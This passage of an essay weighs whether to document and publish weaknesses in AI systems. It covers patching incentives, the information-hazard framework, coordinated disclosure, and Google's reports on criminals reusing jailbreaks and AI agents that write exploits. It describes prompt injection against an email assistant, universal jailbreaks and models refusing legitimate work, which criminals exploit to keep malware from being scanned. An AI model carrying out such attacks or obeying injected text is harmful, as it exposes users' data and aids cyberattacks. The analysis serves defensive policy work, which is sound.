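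The results are easier to reconcile than they look. In total, more than one model found 21 of Echo's 121 issues, or about 17%, which is within the range that Herr and colleagues reported for people. And a small overlap between any two searchers can still leave a flaw exposed if many people are searching. Suppose that 20 attackers search independently and each has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is:

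1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

AI makes it cheap to be one of the 20. In Echo's test, the search cost about $22 with the cheapest model and $303 with the most expensive.

These figures all describe ordinary software flaws, which are an imperfect comparison for structural vulnerabilities in AI. Attackers do not need to rediscover prompt injection, because it has been public since 2022. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers found universal jailbreaks by combining simple techniques that were already public, which attackers could do too. Someone who plants a fault in a model's training data already knows about it, though others might never notice it.

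### What people do once they know

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that public disclosure makes software vendors fix flaws faster. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. In another 2010 study, *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, Arora and other co-authors found that vendors also patched faster when other companies' products had the same flaw.

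Vendors may need this pressure because they have reasons for secrecy besides security. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security motive from the wish to beat competitors. A company might call a weakness too dangerous to discuss when the weakness is mainly embarrassing.

The studies show that publicity speeds up patching, but not that a private record does, and they cover only flaws that a vendor could patch. For AI products, the evidence is mostly a handful of cases. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft that an attacker could use an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without any click from the user. Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. OpenAI's patch against the extraction of training data is another case.

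Other reports have produced no action. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that its model would give detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that the openness of a developer's reporting channels depends more on outside pressure than on the severity of the risk. That seems plausible, since Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological risks is still much more restrictive.

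Buyers and regulators have even less information than vendors. A hospital choosing between two email assistants cannot tell which is safer if neither company describes its product's weaknesses. Most participants in a 2022 CSET workshop agreed that organisations using AI should share information about threats, and that developers of high-risk systems should prioritise transparency.

#### Too many reports

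Knowledge of weaknesses can also accumulate faster than anyone can use it. Stenberg finds that AI-written reports to curl are now mostly accurate about the code, though many describe ordinary bugs. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and few include a fix. Echo's models produced 446 findings, which filtering reduced to 121 distinct issues. The models rated 45% of their findings as high or critical, but only 26% kept that rating after validation. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, once taught new colleagues that every report deserved a prompt answer. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding possible flaws to working out which ones are real.

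A record of a weakness can also fail to reach the people who need it. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that warning vendors before publishing was not common practice among researchers.

People must know about a weakness to act on it, but they often know and do nothing. Documentary analysis can make it easier to act if it describes classes of weakness rather than individual cases. The email assistant's maker can act much more easily on one page about a class of weakness than on 400 separate reports of messages that fooled the model.

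### The cost of acting late

Fixes take time to reach everyone. In large organisations, a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines, according to *SoK*. Design weaknesses in physical products are harder to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys, which is a simple decision while a building is being designed but expensive once it is finished.

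A late fix to an AI service may cost hardly more than an early one, because a provider that runs the model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, as Microsoft did with Copilot. But a company cannot do this with a model that people have downloaded, and it cannot undo harm that has already happened. Features also get harder to remove with time, because customers who have built their working day around an assistant that sends mail by itself will complain if they lose it.

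A small calculation shows when acting early makes sense. Suppose that a confirmation screen for the email assistant costs $20,000 to add before launch and $50,000 afterwards. Suppose too that an attack would do $350,000 of damage before the company could respond, and that the company would otherwise add the screen only after an attack. If p is the probability of an attack, acting early is cheaper on average when:

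20,000 < p × (50,000 + 350,000)

This gives a threshold of 5%. The threshold rises to about 9% if the screen would prevent only half of the damage, as may well happen with a structural vulnerability.

A company will probably not know whether the chance of a weakness being exploited is 2% or 20%, which is an argument for waiting to learn from real attacks. Google's pilot of hazard analysis suggests that early work can be useful, but one pilot is not much evidence. The argument for acting early is most convincing if the damage would be irreversible, or if the precaution is as simple as not granting the system a permission.

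### Whether finding holes makes software safer

Software might be no safer even if people find, report and promptly fix its weaknesses. Herr and colleagues trace this doubt to Eric Rescorla, who argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that finding and patching flaws had little long-term benefit. If patching were depleting a program's flaws, people should find fewer as the program ages. Rescorla could not rule out from his data that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years. In that case, each fix removes a flaw that attackers would probably never have found, while the announcement tells them about it.

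The argument therefore depends on how many flaws there are and how often people find the same ones. Ablon and Bogart reason that a low rate of rediscovery may mean flaws are so plentiful that another is usually available, in which case disclosing one protects people only a little. More recently, HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* says that patching one flaw is "noise" if a program has 6,000. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, argues that flaws used to seem rare only because people found them slowly. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for two weeks and filed 112 unique bug reports, even though experts had already spent many years checking the browser.

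Andy Ozment answered Rescorla the same year with data on Microsoft's security bulletins, in which just under 8% of flaws had more than one independent finder. That share is low, but high enough that some fixes must have kept flaws away from attackers. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter looked directly for signs that the supply of flaws was shrinking, using seven and a half years of data on the operating system OpenBSD. They found strong evidence that people were reporting its oldest flaws less and less often. The decline was slow, and OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful, so the result counts against Rescorla's argument without refuting it in general.

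Recent news is also inconclusive. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, cites a Google finding that exploitation almost doubled as disclosures soared. This could mean that disclosure helps attackers, that attackers also have AI, or both. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that the same research found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Fixing such flaws should be worth more than fixing average ones.

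Rescorla's doubt applies most to fixing flaws one at a time, as developers do when they block individual jailbreaks, and less to changing the design. Requiring the user's approval before the email assistant can send mail covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and it matters little how many there are. An analyst who wants to answer Rescorla should therefore look for weaknesses that can be remedied by limiting what the system can do.

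### The incentive to keep no records

A developer may have a selfish reason to avoid documenting its systems' weaknesses. Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and an internal memo describing the danger is strong evidence that the company knew about it. Legal scholars quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Reports from outsiders create the same problem, so a developer also has an incentive to leave them unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise this as a possible reason for silences like SpaceXAI's, although an overworked safety team could produce the same silence.

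AI developers worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but backed away from it after public criticism. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start.

Keeping no records is a poor legal defence when a danger is well known, because courts commonly consider what a careful company should have known as well as what it did know. The email assistant's maker could hardly claim that it had never heard of prompt injection. A record can even help the company if it shows that someone noticed the problem, considered the options and chose a sensible precaution. It does the most damage if it shows that the company understood a risk and decided that the fix was too expensive, but those are also the risks that customers would most want documented.

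One reason not to leave documentation entirely to developers is that they may create evidence against themselves by recording weaknesses in their own products. Academics, standards bodies and government institutes can describe a class of weakness without that risk. They know less about each product than its developer does, but publishing the description makes it harder for any developer to claim it did not know about that class of weakness.

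### Recording a weakness without publishing it

The arguments so far support looking for weaknesses, writing them down and telling someone who can act. Publishing them needs a further reason, which is that informing a wider audience will help defence more than it will enable new attacks. Lent and colleagues point out that security researchers have to weigh the harm of doing a study against the harm of not doing it. Researchers could conclude that a study is well worth doing and that part of it should stay private.

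A private record can also be stolen. A group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, including the exploit that made the WannaCry attack possible. Clary notes that the RAND data do not measure this danger, since they cover flaws that other people found independently, not stolen ones. The risk is smaller if the record contains no working exploit, but a thief could still learn from it where to look.

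Even a vague description of a weakness may now be enough to find it. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a security flaw from little more than a rumour of it, before the public patch was available. This is a problem for documentary analysis, because describing a weakness without giving the attack is supposed to be the safe option. Valsorda draws the opposite lesson from similar facts, arguing that confidentiality protects users much less than it used to because attackers can ask their own models. Bagnall thinks confidentiality still has some value, because unskilled attackers may wait for a patch or an announcement, which AI also makes easier to turn into an exploit.

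Two facts about the same product can belong in different cells of Swire's table. Every competent attacker already assumes that an email assistant mixes strangers' text with its user's requests. The maker loses almost nothing by disclosing this, and its customers can then decide what the assistant may access. But if an analyst notices that the current version can reach a folder it was never supposed to open, the analyst should tell the maker well before anyone else.

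## The argument that publishing weaknesses makes misuse cheaper

Publishing a weakness saves attackers the trouble of finding it. Critics argue that this can do more harm than good, especially if nobody can fix the weakness. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general problem an information hazard, meaning a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

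Three of the kinds of information hazard that Bostrom listed apply to reports about AI weaknesses. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A general idea can be dangerous even without the details. Drawing attention to something already public can also help a malicious person who had not known where to look. Documentary analysis leaves out working jailbreak prompts, which are dangerous data, but its descriptions can still spread a dangerous idea or draw attention to one.

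### The GPT-2 debate

AI researchers began to debate publication seriously in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news, so it released the model in stages, with the smaller versions first. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

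OpenAI's critics made the same comparison. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised the delay, saying such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a similar model, he accepted that it carried dangers but argued that these were a reason for openness.

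A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that defenders could study the threat and learn to detect it. The team expected malicious people to build their own models anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper found that both sides of this debate had borrowed heavily from computer security. They accepted that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. But they saw no reason to assume the same of AI research, where some misuse relies on people believing what they read, which no patch can prevent.

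### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of research would increase or reduce deliberate misuse. Most of their answer depends on four factors.

| Factor | Publishing is safer if | Publishing is more dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession | Attackers would get the knowledge anyway | Attackers would get it only from the publication |
| Capacity to apply it | Attackers would still need rare skills or equipment | The publication contains everything they need |
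| Availability of a fix | A small change removes the weakness | The weakness is part of the basic design |
| Cost of spreading the fix | One company can protect everyone at once | Many people each have to replace something |

By design, the framework excludes the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories. A publication could therefore make misuse worse under the framework and still be worthwhile overall.

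#### Who would have known anyway

Attackers can discover knowledge themselves or get it from other attackers. Sharing makes rediscovery more dangerous, since one skilled person can supply many others. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service may already know about a weakness that thousands of petty criminals have not heard of.

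Researchers sometimes defend publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if everyone accepts it, everyone publishes. They recommend asking "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good question for a conference or professional body writing rules, but it is less helpful to a lone analyst who expects ten others to publish anyway, since staying silent would protect nobody.

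The same test applies to defenders, who gain little from another warning about a problem they already know. Attackers and defenders have both known about prompt injection since 2022, so one more general description of it should make little difference to either.

#### The attackers in the middle

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". More skilled people don't need the publication, and less skilled people can't use it.

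The width of the band depends on what researchers publish. If they publish an insight that only a few of the world's best scientists could have had, the band extends upwards to almost every expert. Publishing code that anyone can run extends it downwards to people with hardly any skill. A paper, its code and a trained model can each help a different group of attackers.

AI agents are probably changing which attackers benefit from a published weakness. Unskilled attackers who could not have exploited it before can now ask an agent to do the technical work. But some attackers who would have needed the publication can now use an agent to find the weakness without it. The net effect on the number of attackers who benefit is unclear.

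Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. The Grover team used a detector to remove the fake articles it could recognise. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the team trained the detector on many of them. An attacker with the same detector could use it to select articles that it would miss.

#### Locks and software

The master-key weakness shows how the framework applies outside software. Matt Blaze, who published it in 2003, came from computer security, where publishing weaknesses was normal. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

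Their complaint was reasonable under the framework. A tenant with an ordinary key and some skill could use the finding immediately, while defenders would have to replace locks by hand all over the world. On the other hand, a building owner who didn't know about the problem could hardly decide whether to keep using master keys. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

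Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to give up.

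This reasoning applies less well to weaknesses in AI systems themselves. An AI product has a maker who can change it, so its weaknesses fall somewhere between software flaws and master keys. The email assistant's maker cannot make the model reliably separate instructions from data, but it can quickly remove the assistant's ability to send mail for every customer at once. A developer whose model people have already downloaded is much more like a lock manufacturer, because it cannot change the copies they have.

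### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the same publication can help or harm. Suppose 10 attackers know about a weakness in 1,000 systems. Each attacker can attack every system, so there are 10,000 attacker-target pairs. After publication, 30 attackers know about the weakness, but some owners protect their systems.

| Case | Pairs before publication | Pairs after publication |
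|---|---|---|
| A patch protects 90% of systems | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | 30 × 100 = 3,000 |
| The weakness is structural, and owners can protect only 10% | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | 30 × 900 = 27,000 |
| The weakness is structural, but all 30 attackers already knew | 30 × 1,000 = 30,000 | 30 × 900 = 27,000 |

In general, if the number of attackers rises from A₀ to A₁ and a share s of systems becomes protected, publication reduces the number of pairs when:

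A₁ × (1 − s) < A₀

If the number of attackers triples, owners have to protect more than two-thirds of the systems. If they can protect only 10%, the number of attackers can grow by no more than about 11%. With 11 attackers there would be 9,900 pairs, slightly fewer than at the start, but with 12 there would be 10,800.

The patch in the first case also takes time to arrive. Suppose it reaches 90% of systems one month after publication, and that nobody would have fixed the weakness otherwise. Over a year, the monthly pairs add up to 120,000 without publication and 63,000 with it (30,000 in the first month and 3,000 in each of the other eleven). Publication would still give the lower total if the patch took three months, but not if it took four.

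Counting pairs treats all attackers as equally dangerous, though they are not. It also exaggerates the effect of extra attackers if the original ones were already attacking every system they could, because a second thief who breaks into the same mailbox may find little left to take. The example is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Supporters of publication tend to assume that most attackers already know about the weakness or that most systems can be protected, and critics doubt both assumptions.

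### What happens to ordinary software after disclosure

The best evidence about disclosure comes from ordinary software. It is a partial guide to how attackers respond to new information, but a weaker guide to structural weaknesses in AI, which usually have no complete patch.

#### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras describe a study, first published in 2012, in which they looked for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. They used records from 11 million computers running Symantec security software. They took malicious files known to exploit a particular flaw and checked whether anyone had downloaded one before the flaw was disclosed. They found that this had happened with 18 flaws, 11 of which had not been known to be attacked before disclosure.

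After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws, measured in different malicious files rather than victims, rose by a factor of up to about 100,000. Depending on the flaw, Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more of these files per day. Some were probably the same attack repackaged, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase. They think it more likely that other criminals copied attacks that had already proved effective.

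All 18 flaws already had working exploits when they became public, so other criminals had something to copy. The increase might therefore be smaller for a weakness that an analyst documents before anyone has exploited it. But for 42% of the flaws in the study that had not been exploited earlier, exploits still appeared within 30 days of disclosure.

The study also contains evidence against keeping flaws secret. Attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case for 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers in the data, but the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it. Victims had almost no defence until a flaw was disclosed. Many more attackers exploited it afterwards, but the number of vulnerable computers fell as people installed patches.

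Bilge and Dumitras leave open which of these is worse overall, because their data did not show how quickly people install patches after a disclosure.

#### Turning fixes into attacks

A fix can reveal the weakness it corrects, because anyone who can read the changed code can work out what was wrong. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser in public code before users receive them in an update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments by the research organisation Epoch AI on whether a freely available model could exploit this delay.

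GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. It successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only information available when each version came out. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12. A real attacker could have used the results to read files and steal passwords from anyone who visited a malicious web page.

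The $1,000 figure leaves out the preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment to run them in. A similar amount spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Ament and colleagues reported to Mozilla and which was fixed on 27 October.

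So published fixes alone were not always enough, and the result may not apply to other software. But an attacker who had already paid for the preparation could repeat the attack cheaply with each new release. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the model supplied much of the capacity attackers would otherwise have needed, and the middle band grew to include people with a modest budget and little expertise.

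Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. They don't say whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall. The danger of revealing a fix early is much smaller for an AI service that runs on its provider's own computers. The email assistant's maker, for example, can change its filters without showing anyone the new code.

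#### Rumours and the PHP flaws

Attackers may not need to see the fix to find a flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, the programmer whom Schneier quotes on finding a flaw from a rumour, helps maintain the programming language OCaml and described the experience in August 2026. Willison thought it showed that open-source projects needed new processes, because they could no longer rely on the usual period of secrecy before a fix to protect anyone. This is one expert's experience, however, and someone who knew the software less well might have learned much less from the same rumour.

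Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, raised the same worry in October 2026. A team called Calif found one of them using an OpenAI model. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) says that the security company Wiz independently found and reported both. Wiz would therefore have known about Calif's flaw without Calif's work, which makes this a clear case of counterfactual possession, although both finders were defenders. After two months of work on the response, OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

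### Criminal use of published AI weaknesses

Google's reports on how attackers use AI are among the few sources on whether attackers reuse published weaknesses in AI systems. The earliest relevant report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), covers how known government-backed hackers and propagandists had used Google's Gemini assistant. Google found a handful of cases in which they had copied jailbreak prompts from the internet and added their own request, such as one for malicious code. All of these attempts failed. Google saw no original or persistent attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards.

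This is some evidence that a published jailbreak may be of little use to attackers, presumably because the developer can read it too. But the report covered mainly state-backed groups, not ordinary criminals, and only activity on one company's product that Google had linked to a known group. An attacker who had read about a weakness and written an original prompt would have been much harder to notice than one who pasted a well-known prompt.

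Criminals have since found ways to make money from jailbreaks. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described underground services that were advertised as independent AI models but ran on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers don't need to know how to jailbreak a model, so one seller's skill can serve many buyers. This is the kind of sharing among attackers that Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind.

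The May 2026 edition of Google's threat tracker describes attackers experimenting with an archive of more than 85,000 real cases of ordinary software flaws, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform collected between 2010 and 2016. Giving such cases to a model can help it recognise similar mistakes in other code. This suggests that a catalogue of weaknesses can help attackers long after the original flaws have been fixed. Google did not report how many new flaws the attackers found this way.

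The same edition reports that criminals had an exploit for an unpublished flaw, and that Google believed they had developed the exploit with AI. They planned to use it in a large attack, but Google found the flaw beforehand and may have prevented the attack. Criminals who can find such flaws themselves have less need of published ones.

In a case from the second quarter of 2026, Google found that a criminal group had exploited the safeguards of AI security scanners to stop them from inspecting its malware, according to Calcalist's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it*. The weakness, models' tendency to refuse legitimate work along with dangerous work, was already well known, and the RAND study treats it as a trade-off in training. It is not known whether the group learned of it from a publication or noticed it while using a chatbot.

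Google's newest report, from 16 November 2026, is mostly about published tools. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that several groups had used open-source AI agents, built for security testing, in real break-ins. The FBI had issued a warning about one of these tools three days earlier. Google also found a server on which several AI models compared web applications before and after a patch, then wrote and launched attacks without human involvement. Criminals were using a method similar to one Epoch AI had tested in the laboratory.

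However, Markovic also mentions large numbers of AI-written exploits that fail despite the claims made for them, and Google found that the open-source agents leave traces that make them easier to catch. Google expects the agents to become stealthier and more sophisticated.

Together, the reports provide good evidence that attackers reuse ready-made tools and newly published patches, but much less that they reuse published descriptions of AI weaknesses. The clearest cases involve prompts that were already written or access that was already for sale. But a general description is less likely to leave a trace, so its absence from these reports does not prove that attackers never use one.

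### Grading what a weakness adds

Publishing a weakness matters less if attackers could do the same thing with tools they already have. Uplift is the difference between what attackers can do with the published information and what they can do without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) measures uplift from AI as the extra harm attackers caused by using it, based on the speed, scale and depth of their operations. This can be measured only after the harm has happened, so it cannot help someone decide what to publish.

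Anthropic has also drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks before anyone uses them to cause harm. It published the draft when it restored public access to its Fable 5 model. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four axes.

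| Axis | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It gives expert-level results or speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | It works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack? | The model does most of the work |
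| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the jailbreak? | It is already public, or easy to find |

On the scale, capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could therefore help expert hackers a great deal but be hard for them to use.

Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding makes sense for dangers that multiply each other if each extra point stands for a similar proportional increase, as on the Richter scale. Anthropic describes the levels as logarithmic "in spirit", so the arithmetic is only approximate.

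If the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak gets a CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Doing the same today would give zero capability gain, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

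The scale supports part of the critics' argument. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is public, so publication can raise its severity without changing how it works. Assessors may also raise the final level if a vulnerability is structural and nobody can fix it soon. But the scale also gives a zero for existing capabilities, which supports the other side because it treats information that adds nothing to an attacker's tools as harmless.

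Assessors need to know what every other model and tool can currently do. This changes from month to month, so an old grade may be too high or too low. A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own product also has a reason to score them low. Anthropic's rule that nobody may lower the final level below the calculated one does not help with this, because the calculation depends on scores the assessors choose.

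The scale would need changes to suit the email assistant. Someone who exploits prompt injection usually gains access to another person's mailbox, not expertise in hacking. A comparable scale would have to measure how much easier prompt injection is than tricking the user with an ordinary fraudulent email.

### Replies to the criticism

#### Defenders can act without a patch

Defenders have options besides patching, which critics who stress the lack of a patch may underestimate. An organisation that knows about prompt injection can choose an assistant that cannot send mail, deny the assistant access to confidential folders, or decide not to buy one. It can also insure against damage or get the supplier to agree to pay for it.

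In the worked example, publishing a structural weakness left 27,000 pairs instead of 10,000, but containment could still make publication less harmful overall. If customers responded by limiting what their assistants could do, and this reduced the average damage of an attack by more than 63%, the total expected damage would be lower than without publication. Removing the ability to send mail might achieve this for attacks that depend on forwarding private messages.

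This reply works well for customers who can change how they use a product, but it fails when the victims are other people. If someone jailbreaks a model to write malware, the victims may never have used that model, and they have no permission to revoke or contract to renegotiate. Only the developer can contain the danger, and it could do so after a private report. The email assistant raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since people who write to its user have no say in whether an AI reads their messages.

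#### Secrecy leaves buyers exposed

Buyers cannot protect themselves against a weakness they have never heard of. Bilge and Dumitras's average of 312 days suggests how long attacks can continue while a weakness remains undisclosed. Anthropic notes that security professionals have long considered responsible disclosure a net benefit, because it helps the people who can fix a flaw more than it helps attackers. According to Anthropic, the US government takes the same view of most newly discovered software flaws.

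That view rests largely on experience with flaws that someone can fix. Arora and his co-authors found that vendors tend to patch faster under public pressure, but pressure achieves less if no complete patch exists. Buyers may also have no safer alternative, because every competing product can share a structural weakness. They could still buy none of them, though a small company whose competitors all use email assistants may not feel free to go without one.

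Sellers could in principle warn their customers without informing the public. This is realistic for a product with twenty corporate customers, but a warning to a hundred thousand would almost certainly leak. In any case, customers rarely need the details of an attack. To decide what the assistant may access, they need to know that a stranger's message can influence it and what could happen as a result.

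#### A description gives less than working code

An attacker who has only a description of a class of weakness still has to turn it into a working attack. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that a paper is harder for unskilled attackers to apply if it comes without code or practical tools. Google's reports are consistent with this, since the attackers they describe mostly used finished prompts, tools and services. Leaving out the working example should therefore keep some people below the middle band.

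Leaving out tools also makes the description less useful to unskilled defenders. The email assistant's maker might want a working example to test a new filter, and a small company may not have the staff to write one. Shevlane and Dafoe add that a publication without tools often prompts other people to build them, in which case the protection is only temporary.

AI agents weaken this reply further because they can do much of the work that the description leaves out. Madhavapeddy's agents needed only a rumour, and GLM 5.3 started from fixes that contained no exploit. Both cases involved ordinary software, whose code the agents could search. An agent attacking a hosted AI product would have to learn by sending it messages, which the provider can count and block. That may make it harder to turn a description into a working attack, though nobody has measured how much harder.

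How much a description helps attackers also depends on whether the idea is new. If an analyst discovers a class of weakness that nobody has considered, the idea may be the most valuable part of the publication, especially to skilled attackers who had not thought of it. They can write their own code, so omitting it from the publication would hardly slow them down.

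## Who is told, what is withheld and when

An analyst who leaves a working example out of a public report can still give it to the people who need it. The email assistant's maker might get the full details, while its customers get a warning about which permissions to switch off and everyone else gets a paragraph about the type of weakness.

### Between secrecy and full publication

Researchers rarely have to choose between silence and publishing everything. They have several options in between, each with its own drawback.

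| Option | Who learns about the weakness | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it private | Only the finder | Nobody else can act on it |
| Tell the developer under a permanent confidentiality agreement | The finder and one developer | Customers and other developers stay exposed |
| Coordinated disclosure | Those who can fix it, and later the public | There may be no fix to wait for |
| Publish a description and restrict the details | Everyone learns the class, and a few people see the evidence | Most readers have to take the evidence on trust |
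| Publish everything | Everyone | Attackers get a working example |

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, used a split release. It describes a public set with the test protocol, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results. Only peer reviewers and the affected companies could get the full transcripts. Reviewers could also ask for a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal that lets an auditor check that nobody has altered the restricted data.

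The industry group MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks, recommends telling developers in general terms how their model failed, without showing them the exact prompts (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). A developer who had the prompts might train the model to resist those and leave it just as weak against others. Authorised auditors could still inspect everything under controlled conditions.

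These policies conflict because the same examples are useful both for repairing a model and for testing the repair. A tester with 50 examples could give the developer 10 and use the other 40 to check whether the fix works on prompts the developer has never seen.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and, where feasible, publish enough for others to replicate their work. But when that work involves a dangerous jailbreak, the evaluator wants to prevent strangers from fully replicating it.

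### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells those who can fix a weakness first, and the public after an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has managed this process for software since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC divides it into six phases. If an analyst discovered that the email assistant could open a folder it was never supposed to reach, they would go roughly like this:

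1. **Discovery.** The analyst notices the problem.
2. **Reporting.** The analyst tells the assistant's maker, or asks a coordinator such as CERT/CC to do so.
3. **Validation and prioritisation.** The maker checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is compared with others.
4. **Remediation.** The maker develops a fix and tests it.
5. **Public awareness.** The maker or the analyst announces the vulnerability and the remedy.
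6. **Deployment.** The fix reaches the systems in use.

Customers who install software themselves need to know about a fix before they can deploy it, so the announcement has to come first. The email assistant runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can deploy the fix first and announce it afterwards.

The embargo lasts from the report to the announcement. By default, CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* schedules publication 45 days after the first attempt to contact the vendor, though CERT/CC can negotiate another date with the reporter. Because the 45 days start with that attempt, a vendor cannot extend the embargo by not replying. CERT/CC also turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or CERT/CC lacks the staff.

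Under an embargo, the finder of a weakness agrees to delay publication so that the vendor has time to protect its users, and the vendor accepts that it cannot keep the weakness secret indefinitely.

### Why structural weaknesses fit badly

#### No patch to wait for

Keeping a weakness secret for forty-five days is worthwhile if a fix is ready by then. If there is still no fix, users have spent that time unaware of the weakness and are as exposed as they were on the first day.

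Lent and colleagues explain that when no patch exists, developers have to give users guidance on reducing the risk or deciding whether to accept it. One of their examples is LAION-5B, a huge collection of images for training AI, in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its makers took the collection offline, but that did not change the models already trained on it. Each model's developer had to decide whether to retrain, and could make that decision only because the researchers had disclosed the problem.

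An embargo can still be useful for a structural weakness if the developer can limit the damage. The email assistant's maker might need two weeks to add a confirmation screen before a new method of prompt injection becomes public. The embargo should last only as long as that work takes, because waiting for a complete fix would keep customers uninformed indefinitely.

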